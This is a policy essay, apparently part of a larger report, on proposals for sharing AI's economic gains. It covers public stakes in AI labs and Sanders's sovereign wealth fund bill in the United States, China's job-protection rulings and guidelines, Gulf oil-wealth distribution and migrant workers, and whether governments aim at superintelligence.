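The paper's plans for people who lose their jobs are more useful to them. Unemployment benefits and wage insurance would expand automatically when labour-market data worsened, and workers could keep their benefits when they changed employers. The government would need money for this just when fewer people were paying taxes on wages.

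### Taxes on capital and automation

Payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security, the American public pension system. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that they would raise less if income moved from wages to profits. It suggests higher taxes on corporate income, on the capital gains of the rich or on AI-driven returns, and possibly a tax on automated labour. It pairs these taxes with incentives for companies that keep and retrain workers.

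A tax on automated labour would be the hardest to design because officials would have to decide which software replaces a worker, and even a spreadsheet does work that clerks once did. The economist Dean Baker prefers a higher corporate income tax on all companies, which avoids that question. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also proposed a tax on AI to help displaced workers, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026).

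Profit taxes can take a long time to raise money from a growing industry. A company that spends everything it earns on research and data centres has little profit to tax, even if investors value it at a trillion dollars. If the public owned shares, it would immediately have a claim on the profits that investors expect, but it would also bear the risk that those profits never come.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

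In its April paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The company left open who should provide the initial money.

Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in July that Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. He wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not agreed to take part, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

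OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March funding round, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Dividing that among about 340 million Americans would give each person a single payment of about $125. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out a 4% return, each person would get about $5 a year.

The stake may now be worth more, because OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would raise the yearly payment to about $7. But investors have not yet agreed to that price. In September the company hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, Rao reported in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (2026). It lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

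Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion for about 740,000 residents, or roughly $120,000 each. That is almost a thousand times what OpenAI's 5% would provide per American, yet Alaska paid each resident only $1,000 in 2025.

Altman's earlier proposal was much larger. According to Gardels, he suggested that companies above a certain valuation should give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own more than 5% of each company by the third year and about half after 28 years.

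### Trump's voluntary stakes

President Trump wants companies to offer shares voluntarily. In June he told reporters that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026). Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That would be about $176 per American if the government passed it on.

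It is unclear whether the gains would reach people. Officials have discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Congress created these investment accounts for children in 2025, so most adults would get nothing directly. Anthropic has suggested a broader version, "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people capital before they lose income and prioritize those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes both ideas.

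Officials have also considered a sovereign wealth fund. Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a president cannot create such a fund by executive order. Without a law specifying who gets the money, the government could spend it or use it to reduce the deficit.

The stakes the US government already holds in companies such as Intel offer little reassurance, because they have less oversight than the shares it bought during the 2008 financial crisis. Congress gave the 2008 programme its own inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits, and the current holdings have none of these (Fortune, 2026).

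As of July, the White House had published no details of a plan for government stakes in AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). By early December there was still no public sign of a deal with any lab. A deal is now harder to arrange because Anthropic has since sold shares on the stock market and would have to convince many more shareholders that giving away a stake was justified. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027.

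### Sanders's 50% tax

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. The bill would make large AI companies hand over 50% of their shares as a one-time tax. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, and would pay 5% of its value each year to the Treasury for direct payments and other measures to raise living standards.

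A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. The members would include people who represent workers, AI safety, privacy and public safety, and no more than four could come from the same party.

The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the AI company could not lend to the other businesses, own shares in them or share directors with them.

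*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, promises more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. If the fund is worth $7 trillion, its 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, enough to cover the $340 billion needed to pay 340 million people $1,000 each. But that would leave only $10 billion for the education, health care and housing that the bill is also meant to support.

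### Is the fund worth $7 trillion?

Sanders's office gave no calculation for the $7 trillion. A half stake in the covered companies would be worth that much only if the companies were worth $14 trillion in total. The three best-known AI developers preparing to sell shares in June were worth far less. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) put SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion, Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Half of their combined value is about $1.8 trillion, and that includes SpaceX's rockets, which the bill would leave out.

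The table assumes a 4% yearly return on the 5% stakes, and the bill's 5% payout on the larger ones.

| Public stake | Value | Value per American | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at its March valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at the valuation it now seeks | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $180 billion | $530 | $21 |
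| 50% of the same three companies | $1.8 trillion | $5,300 | $265 |
| Sanders's estimate for his fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

The bill covers many more companies than these three, including Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, is worth about $5 trillion. That leaves roughly $5.4 trillion that would have to come from the AI businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and smaller companies. Those four are worth more than that in total, so $7 trillion is possible, but only if AI accounts for a large part of their value. Nobody can say how large that part is, because AI is now built into products such as Google's search engine.

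The tax would probably also lower the valuations it depends on. Google can spend heavily on AI because it earns so much from advertising. After a forced separation, its AI business would lose that funding, and investors would presumably pay less for it.

Another difficulty is finding the yearly cash. Axios notes that the fund may not sell its shares. If its $350 billion a year came from dividends, the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Companies could hardly afford both the dividends and the investment, and many of the AI labs have no profits to distribute.

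Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if share prices fell by half, the yearly payment would fall to about $500.

Even the full $1,000 would not replace a lost salary. Asked about this in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said that having half of the representation in each company mattered more than the payment. To give everyone $1,000 a month at the same payout rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion, nearly twelve times his estimate. A fund of this kind could support people who no longer had work only if AI produced something like the growth that Altman predicts.

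Roll Call (2026) judged the bill, S. 4825, unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Altman told Sanders in June that he supported public ownership but could not accept 50%.

### Would a government with shares regulate AI properly?

The government would earn more from its shares if AI companies grew faster, so it might regulate them less. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership could lead officials to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage AI even where it isn't appropriate. DeHaven adds that the government could not stay neutral as an owner because it also buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them.

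Sanders would answer that the public's votes are meant to block harmful decisions. His bill requires the commissioners to promote workers' welfare and public safety, but also to keep the fund solvent. Every voter would receive a payment that depended on AI share prices, so a senator who proposed an expensive safety rule might have to explain why next year's payment would be smaller.

Washington already has a financial interest in companies' growth because it taxes their profits at 21%. Owning 5% of OpenAI would add little to that interest, but owning half of the industry would add a lot. Norway reduces this conflict of interest by investing its oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, only abroad. An American AI fund could not do the same because most of the leading labs are American, but it could spread its money across many industries, as OpenAI's paper suggests.

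### Is it nationalisation?

The commission would have sweeping influence over the AI industry and the wider American economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one private shareholder to pass its own. This would give Washington less control than full nationalisation, but far more than it has at Intel. The companies or their shareholders could challenge the tax on constitutional grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

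DeHaven argues that Alaska and Norway built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders responds that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, which he considers a public resource. This is a good reason to give the public something, but it doesn't explain why the share should be 50%. It also applies better to OpenAI than to Nvidia, whose value comes from designing chips.

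Axios points out that the tax would reduce the value of pension savings. Most people would still gain more than they lost if the fund worked as promised. Assuming AI shares are distributed like other shares, the poorer 90% of Americans own 7% of them. They would lose about $1,600 each on average and gain a share of the fund worth $20,600.

Some critics told The Center Square that the bill would weaken American companies against foreign rivals and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved if it kept its management in the United States or kept most of its old shareholders. It would have less power over a founder who started a new lab in London or Toronto. Investors would also have reason to pay less for young American AI companies, because they would lose half their shares if the companies succeeded.

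### Is OpenAI acting in its own interest?

OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", but it also has selfish reasons to offer shares. News of the 5% idea came six days after OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, when it badly needed goodwill in Washington. Giving up 5% would also cost it far less than the 50% Sanders proposes, and a government that owned shares might be more willing to rescue the company in a crisis. The British magazine Prospect raises the possibility that the public would receive part of some very expensive businesses that lose money.

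A policy can benefit a company and still help the public, but these motives are a reason to set conditions. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, and Congress could demand the same of any voluntary deal. OpenAI could show it is serious by committing its own 5% without waiting for rivals to join.

### People outside the United States

None of the proposed American funds would pay people in other countries. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper mostly concerns the United States, although it says the solutions "must ultimately be global".

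The omission is harder for Sanders to defend, because he bases the public's claim on the collective knowledge of humanity. If everyone whose culture helped train the models deserves a share, his $350 billion a year should be split among more than eight billion people, or about $43 each. A novelist in Nigeria has as good a claim as one in Vermont, but his bill would pay only the American.

The Nigerian novelist could get free or cheap AI without an international agreement. To also get a share of the profits, she would probably need her own government to tax AI companies' local sales or buy their shares.

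## How would the gains reach people in China and the Gulf?

In China and the Gulf the state already owns part of the AI industry, while Americans are still arguing over whether the public should own any of theirs. State ownership does not guarantee ordinary people any of the proceeds, however. China's government mostly offers people work, better public services and cheap technology. The Gulf monarchies have spent decades passing oil wealth on to their citizens and could do the same with income from AI, but in several of them most residents are not citizens.

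### China's route through work and services

The State Council promises that everyone will share in the benefits of AI, mainly through new jobs and better services, such as AI tutors and health assistants. It also wants AI products to reach villages as well as cities, and computing power to be affordable.

A farming family would therefore gain when a township clinic catches an illness earlier, or when a child with a weak teacher gets a good AI tutor. These gains can be large, and they reach people who own no shares. But they depend on local governments, many of which are short of money, and they don't replace lost wages.

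The council does recommend that firms use equity and stock options to attract one group, AI specialists, who are already among the country's best-paid workers.

China's constitution describes the state sector as owned by the whole people, but citizens can't sell their share or demand a dividend. The closest Chinese equivalent to the proposed American wealth funds is a programme that gives pension funds 10% of the state's shares in many of its companies. By the end of 2020, the central government had transferred shares worth 1.68 trillion yuan. It could add its stakes in AI companies to the programme, but private shareholders own most of the leading labs, so pensioners would receive little of the labs' profits.

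### Common prosperity without "welfarism"

"Common prosperity" is the Communist Party's name for spreading wealth more evenly. In *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, Xi (2022) recalled that the Party let some people and regions get rich first after 1978. Now it wants the others to catch up. In a December 2021 speech, Xi said that to achieve this, wages should make up a larger share of income, the state should redistribute more through taxes and social security, and willing companies should give to charity.

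Xi accepts redistribution but wants to limit it. He wrote that even a richer China should avoid the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". He cites Latin America as a warning, because he believes populist governments there supported people who didn't work until they could no longer afford it.

This argument assumes that people who want work can find it. If AI removed jobs faster than the economy created new ones, generous benefits would no longer be the main cause of idleness. China is also a long way from the trap Xi describes. In 2025 the minimum state pension for people outside the employee system, most of them rural, was 143 yuan a month, or about $20.

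China's policy is somewhat more flexible than its rhetoric. In 2025 the government introduced a nationwide cash payment of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. It could distribute gains from AI the same way, but it has announced no plan to do so.

Xi's principles for common prosperity also include avoiding numerical targets, according to a commentary published by CSIS. Officials carrying out the AI+ Initiative therefore have a percentage target for adoption but none for how widely the gains are shared.

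### Slowing the loss of jobs

The Chinese government's actions contradict VandeHei's September 2026 claim that China "doesn't get spooled up about white-collar job loss". The labour ministry announced in January that it would issue a policy on AI and employment, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). The State Council's General Office issued the policy on 16 October as guidelines with 18 tasks for ministries and provinces.

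The General Office wants companies to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to move cautiously in industries that employ many people. It encourages them to try a "buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them find other work. Officials must assess the risk to jobs when they review AI projects that need market-access approval and could cause heavy losses. They have more discretion with other projects.

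Companies are free to refuse most of these measures. The General Office sets no minimum length for the buffer period and no penalty for skipping it. The risk assessments could matter more, because they take place while officials can still change a project, but the guidelines set no threshold for acceptable job losses.

The guidelines also have a clause on income distribution, which covers pay for AI staff, rewards for highly skilled people and help for workers to raise the value of their labour. It includes no cash payments or shares for the public. Workers who lose their jobs can get training and career advice, and those with unemployment insurance should receive their benefits in full and on time.

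The government expects AI to create many jobs as well. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reported that new AI-related postings on the recruitment platform Maimai rose 789% in a year. Without the starting number of postings, that figure doesn't show how many jobs AI created. China has also added 83 occupations to its official list since 2021, including AI trainer, but some of these may be new titles for existing jobs.

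### What the courts protect

Chinese workers have a stronger claim when an employer dismisses them illegally. Under the Labour Contract Law, a company may dismiss a worker if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Several employers have argued that AI is such a change.

An employer that had used a worker to collect map data by hand since 2009 switched to automated collection in 2024. The worker won the arbitration that followed, and Beijing's labour authorities included the dispute in their ten model arbitration cases for 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

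A technology company in Hangzhou automated the work of an employee named Zhou, who then refused a demotion. The company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou won in arbitration, and the company lost its appeal. According to Fortune (2026), the court found that the company was neither downsizing nor in financial difficulty, and said that employers cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because technology has advanced.

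A third case, from Guangzhou, shows the limits of this protection. A company abolished the job of a graphic designer named Wei, saying that AI could do the work. Judge Chen Shiyuan told China National Radio that AI could count as a major change if its effect on a particular job were irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. Wei's company still needed designers and couldn't prove that it had seriously offered him another post, so it lost.

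The company had already paid Wei about 41,000 yuan ($6,000), including about 8,000 in place of a month's notice. The court ordered it to pay roughly 35,000 more, a little over four months' salary. An employer that could replace a designer with cheap software would recover that sum within half a year. The rulings make careless dismissals more expensive but are unlikely to stop automation that saves a lot of money.

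They also do nothing for people companies never hire, which matters in a country with youth unemployment of about 19%, roughly twice the American rate. A graduate who has never had a job has no contract to defend and cannot claim unemployment insurance, which requires at least a year of contributions. Many delivery riders and other flexible workers have the same problem. The General Office wants to bring more of them into the pension system and extend trials of work-injury insurance.

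Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that workers still worry about losing their jobs despite the rulings. They have some reason to worry, since the government that protects them from dismissal is also pressing their employers to adopt AI.

### Chinese doubts about the official route

Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) is much gloomier than any government plan. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with officials at the NDRC, China's planning agency. He agrees with Silicon Valley that AI leads to abundance, and he thinks it is bringing the economy closer to the communist stage that Marx expected, in which plenty and falling prices replace scarcity.

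But Di doubts that people would share this abundance. As machines replace labour, he argues, humanity is dividing into those who control AI and those whom AI controls. The first group would live long, healthy lives, while the second would be poor and ignorant and live in an illusion that others had designed. Di would judge whether a country is truly socialist by how much the two groups' lives differ.

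Di's argument depends on his claim that AI will create few new jobs. Cars put coachmen out of work but created many more jobs for drivers and mechanics, whereas he thinks robots will even build and repair other robots. He expects China's science and engineering graduates to suffer most, since Chinese companies apply AI mainly in factories and laboratories. He also expects paid work to become a privilege, with most people contributing to society by consuming or by giving others emotional support.

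Marx expected a society of plenty to distribute goods according to need, but Di expects "distribution according to disruption", a pun in Chinese on the socialist principle of distribution according to labour. People whose work nobody needs could no longer strike, but they could still frighten the government, and the groups that frightened it most would receive the most money.

Di offers little evidence for the claim about jobs. His main example is a factory café where two robot arms make the coffee and a human "manager" restocks the supplies. He calls his forecast for graduates a hunch. His point about disruption is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on mass unemployment. If officials decide case by case whom to help, people have a reason to make trouble. A fixed legal right to support would weaken that reason, but Di doesn't propose one. His practical advice is mostly about winning foreign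 markets for Chinese AI.

Other Chinese scholars accept more of the official programme but want stronger institutions behind it. They often refer to "Engels' pause", the decades early in the industrial revolution when British output grew much faster than workers' wages. Zhou Wen of Fudan University warns that AI could cause another because its benefits already aren't spreading widely enough, according to a Chinese report from the business outlet Yicai. Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, blames the way people organise production around a technology, and wants a permanent mechanism for sharing the gains. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reported that Wei Qijia, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, would regulate automation that replaces workers without any wider benefit to society.

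The economist Cai Fang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, comes closest to challenging Xi's position on welfare. He argues that AI makes it harder to tell whether someone lost a job through personal circumstances or because the whole economy changed, so social protection should become more universal. Xi asked for more precise redistribution, which is difficult if officials cannot tell who deserves help. Cai also says that technology will not correct itself and that the government should prepare now, while the effect on jobs is still small.

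All these critics work within state institutions, and censorship makes it impossible to know how many people would go further. But research supports their emphasis on institutions. At Peking University, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) reviewed studies of AI and inequality and concluded that the effect depends on which tasks AI replaces, what skills workers have, how companies reorganise and what rules govern the market. They want more research on flexible work and on young people in entry-level jobs, two groups that China's current protections often miss.

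### How the Gulf monarchies share oil wealth

The Gulf states have long supported their citizens with oil income that few of them work to produce. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because their governments get most of their revenue from rent on a natural resource instead of taxes. They pass some of the oil money on through government jobs, cheap fuel and electricity, free schools and hospitals, and help with housing, and they charge citizens no income tax on their wages.

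Government jobs are probably the most important of these benefits. In Kuwait, around four in five working citizens have one. Saudi Arabia and the UAE now push more citizens into private companies, which must meet quotas for hiring them. The UAE also tops up the wages of many citizens who take private jobs.

Saudi Arabia pays cash as well. It introduced the Citizen's Account in 2017 to compensate poorer and middle-income households for higher energy prices and a new sales tax. In 2025 the programme paid about 3 billion riyals a month to households with nearly 10 million members. That is about $80 a month per person, close to the $1,000 a year that Sanders promises Americans.

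Income from AI could enter this system without any new institution. Humain or G42 would sell computing power, pay its suppliers and lenders, and pass profits to its owners, including the sovereign wealth funds. The funds could reinvest the money or hand it to the government, which could spend it on citizens. At each stage, the rulers or people close to them decide how much to pass on. Saudi Arabia's PIF has mostly reinvested its returns.

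The gains may be modest. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at about $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, Humain's planned 1.9 gigawatts would bring in about $25 billion a year, compared with Saudi oil revenue of about $200 billion in 2024. Most of the $25 billion would pay for chips, power and debt. If a fifth remained as profit, it would come to about $260 a year for each of the nearly 20 million Saudi citizens. The same profit would come to more than $4,000 a year for each citizen of the UAE, which has just over a million citizens.

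AI could also disrupt the way these governments share their wealth. Abu Dhabi intends to automate all its government processes, but government jobs are one of the main ways its citizens receive oil money. If software does the paperwork, the emirate will have to keep people in jobs with little to do, find them other work or pay them directly. Quotas for hiring citizens at private companies would also be harder to sustain if AI took over the office jobs that citizens prefer.

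### Migrant workers

Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE and Qatar, about seven in ten in Kuwait, just over half in Bahrain, and a little over four in ten in Saudi Arabia and Oman. They build the data centres, clean the offices and care for citizens' children, and many work as engineers and doctors. Very few can become citizens.

Migrants benefit from Gulf wealth mainly through wages, which are often much higher than they could earn at home. Foreign workers in Saudi Arabia sent about $38 billion abroad in 2024, much of it to families in countries such as India, Egypt and Pakistan. Migrants use the same roads as citizens and can buy some of the same subsidised goods, but they have no claim to the government jobs, housing or cash payments reserved for citizens.

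Foreign workers' right to stay in the Gulf usually depends on having a job. Under the kafala, or sponsorship, system, an employer traditionally controlled a worker's residence permit. Reforms in several countries have made it easier to change employers, though domestic workers often have fewer rights. Since 2023, the UAE has required most employees, including foreigners but not domestic workers, to buy unemployment insurance. It pays 60% of basic salary for up to three months. After that, someone who cannot find another job normally has to leave.

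A Gulf government could therefore automate construction or cleaning without supporting the workers it replaced. Their home countries would lose the wages and have to find work for them. The Gulf monarchies thus have less reason than China to slow automation. They are also freer to present the result as a success, because migrants who lose their jobs and leave no longer appear in national statistics.

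Citizens' position is stronger but not secure. The UAE's constitution makes natural resources the public property of each emirate, and Saudi Arabia's Basic Law makes them the property of the state. Neither gives individuals a right to a share. Governments can reduce benefits, as Saudi Arabia did when it raised energy prices, and can withdraw citizenship. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

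### Which mechanisms already exist?

The Gulf has the most developed system for giving people income they don't work for, but so far oil has funded nearly all of it. China has working courts, unemployment insurance and public services, but its promises of new jobs and early warning for workers remain largely untested. In the United States, people can already use free AI, but public stakes in AI labs are still only proposals.

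| | United States | China | Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets? | Mostly private shareholders | Private shareholders own most labs; the state owns the grid, big banks and telecoms firms | Sovereign wealth funds and companies close to the rulers |
| What do people receive now? | Free or cheap AI, unemployment insurance | Free or cheap AI, public services, unemployment insurance, compensation for illegal dismissal | Citizens get jobs, services, subsidies and some cash; migrants get wages |
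| What exists only as a promise? | Payments from public stakes in AI labs | Enough new jobs to replace lost ones, a buffer period before AI layoffs | AI income large enough to replace much of the oil income |
| Who is largely excluded? | People who own no shares, and everyone abroad | Graduates who have never had a job, many flexible workers | Migrant workers |
| What legal claim does anyone have? | Shareholders to declared dividends, insured workers to benefits | Employees to contract protection, insured workers to benefits | Citizens to benefits that rulers can change, migrants to wages and sometimes short-term insurance |

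## Is superintelligence a goal at all?

How much there will be to share depends partly on what each side is trying to build. Company leaders in both the United States and China name AGI or superintelligence as their aim, and neither government has announced a programme to build superintelligence. Commentators often say that American labs seek superintelligence while China seeks useful applications, but this compares American companies with the Chinese government.

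| Date | Who spoke | Firm or state | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party | State | Attach importance to developing "general AI" and to preventing its risks |
| May 2023 | City of Beijing | State (local) | Promote innovation in "general AI" |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Firm | AGI |
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Advisers to Congress | A government-backed race to AGI |
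| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Firm | Superintelligence |
| June 2025 | Meta | Firm | Superintelligence |
| August 2025 | State Council | State | 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030 |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Firm | Superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Donald Trump, launching the Genesis Mission | State | Faster scientific discovery with AI |
| March 2026 | China's Five-Year Plan | State | Explore paths towards "general AI", with no deadline |

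### Company leaders in both countries

The common claim that American companies are aiming for superintelligence is true of several leading ones. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Amadori and colleagues quote this alongside the founders of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says its only goal and only product is safe superintelligence. Meta put its AI researchers into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team that November.

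Some of these companies' leaders now doubt that people could control what they are trying to build. Alexandr Wang, who left Scale AI to become Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Wang urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. Meta has kept the word "superintelligence" in the name of his division.

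Chinese company leaders have stated much the same aims. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away but would come within our lifetimes. DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress at the time, though Liang was trying to attract researchers.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had already made AGI the company's primary objective, but on 24 September 2025, at Alibaba's cloud computing conference in Hangzhou, he called it only the starting point and superintelligence the final goal. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from recorded human knowledge, then uses tools to help people, and finally learns directly from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses humans. The last stage resembles the recursive self-improvement that Sam Altman describes.

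Wu, like Altman, had a commercial interest in his promise, so it deserves the same caution. In the same speech, he announced that Alibaba would add to its plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure, and the company's shares rose to their highest price in nearly four years.

Wu's speech came only four weeks after the State Council published the AI+ Opinions. Alibaba has good reason to avoid contradicting Beijing in public, because regulators stopped its financial affiliate's share sale in 2020. Wu presumably expected officials to tolerate a private company that pursues superintelligence, though they may not share that aim.

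Chinese labs also have much less money and computing power to pursue superintelligence. But Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, argued in a December 2025 letter that if American labs achieve it, Chinese labs are "probably on a good footing to follow closely". The letter is quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*.

### Does Washington want superintelligence?

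The closest thing to an official American goal is a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), but Congress has not created one.

Trump's order on the Genesis Mission a year later also invoked the Manhattan Project, but its objective is scientific discovery, not AGI. In August 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had rejected the idea of a sudden leap to AGI, pointing out that the leading models were close in performance and that none had gained a clear lead by improving itself.

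Since September 2026, the American government's official language has made its aim harder to understand. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September that he wanted to call AI "super intelligence". He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his Truth Social followers on "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. Stanciuc notes that the executive order Trump signed a week later cites no other consultation.

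The order defines "Super Intelligence" as what American law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. Yet the order justifies the new name by citing the abilities of the most advanced systems. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. Trump also asked his science adviser to consider whether a new definition should replace the statutory one.

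The government's website shows how the change can mislead. Its home page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says America is "in a race for *Super Intelligence*" and intends to win. Anyone who knows the usual meaning of the word would take this for the goal of OpenAI or Meta, but the policy is still about infrastructure, standards and exports. The site argues that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made almost the same argument about the largest "AI ecosystem". The site also gives the name "American SI Stack" to an order from the same month on exporting American AI technology.

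The new name has not fully replaced the old one, even in Washington. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached or nearly reached superintelligence in the usual sense.

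### One agreement with two names

The new vocabulary has already entered diplomacy. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments described the same agreement to discuss AI in different words. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise almost identical. The American text refers to "risks and benefits related to SI" and the Chinese text to "risks and benefits related to AI".

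According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) repeats this as fact. The Chinese text does not support the claim. Xi may have accepted the term in conversation, but his government kept the name it was using before Trump proposed a new one. In May, a foreign ministry spokesperson had announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

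China may have had a practical reason as well as a political one for not translating "superintelligence" literally. The literal translation, chaoji zhineng (超级智能), is the ordinary Chinese term for AI far beyond human ability. If Beijing had used it, Chinese readers could have wrongly concluded that the two governments were setting up talks about machines that don't yet exist, as American readers of the White House text still can.

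### What Chinese documents say about general AI

The AI+ Opinions are the strongest evidence that Beijing wants applications. They do not mention AGI or superintelligence in any of their 14 numbered points. The last point, on safety and security, lists dangers of existing systems: opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias.

A few passages would also suit a government that wanted to keep open the option of building AGI. The council backs research into basic AI theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration". It wants breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and encourages young scientists to explore AI's "uncharted territories". A country that only wanted to install existing models in factories would need little of this. But better models are useful for ordinary applications too, so these passages don't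 show that the government intends to build AGI.

Other Chinese documents do use the phrase tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence". In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for attention to its development. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote it, and the provinces of Anhui and Guangdong issued their own plans that year.

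The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of question. Beijing's measures use it in both senses. One heading treats large models, which already existed, as an example of general AI. Another passage is about finding new paths to general AI through robots, general agents and brain-inspired systems. Translating the phrase as "AGI" throughout therefore makes the city sound more like OpenAI than it does in Chinese, while using "general-purpose AI" throughout hides its more ambitious research.

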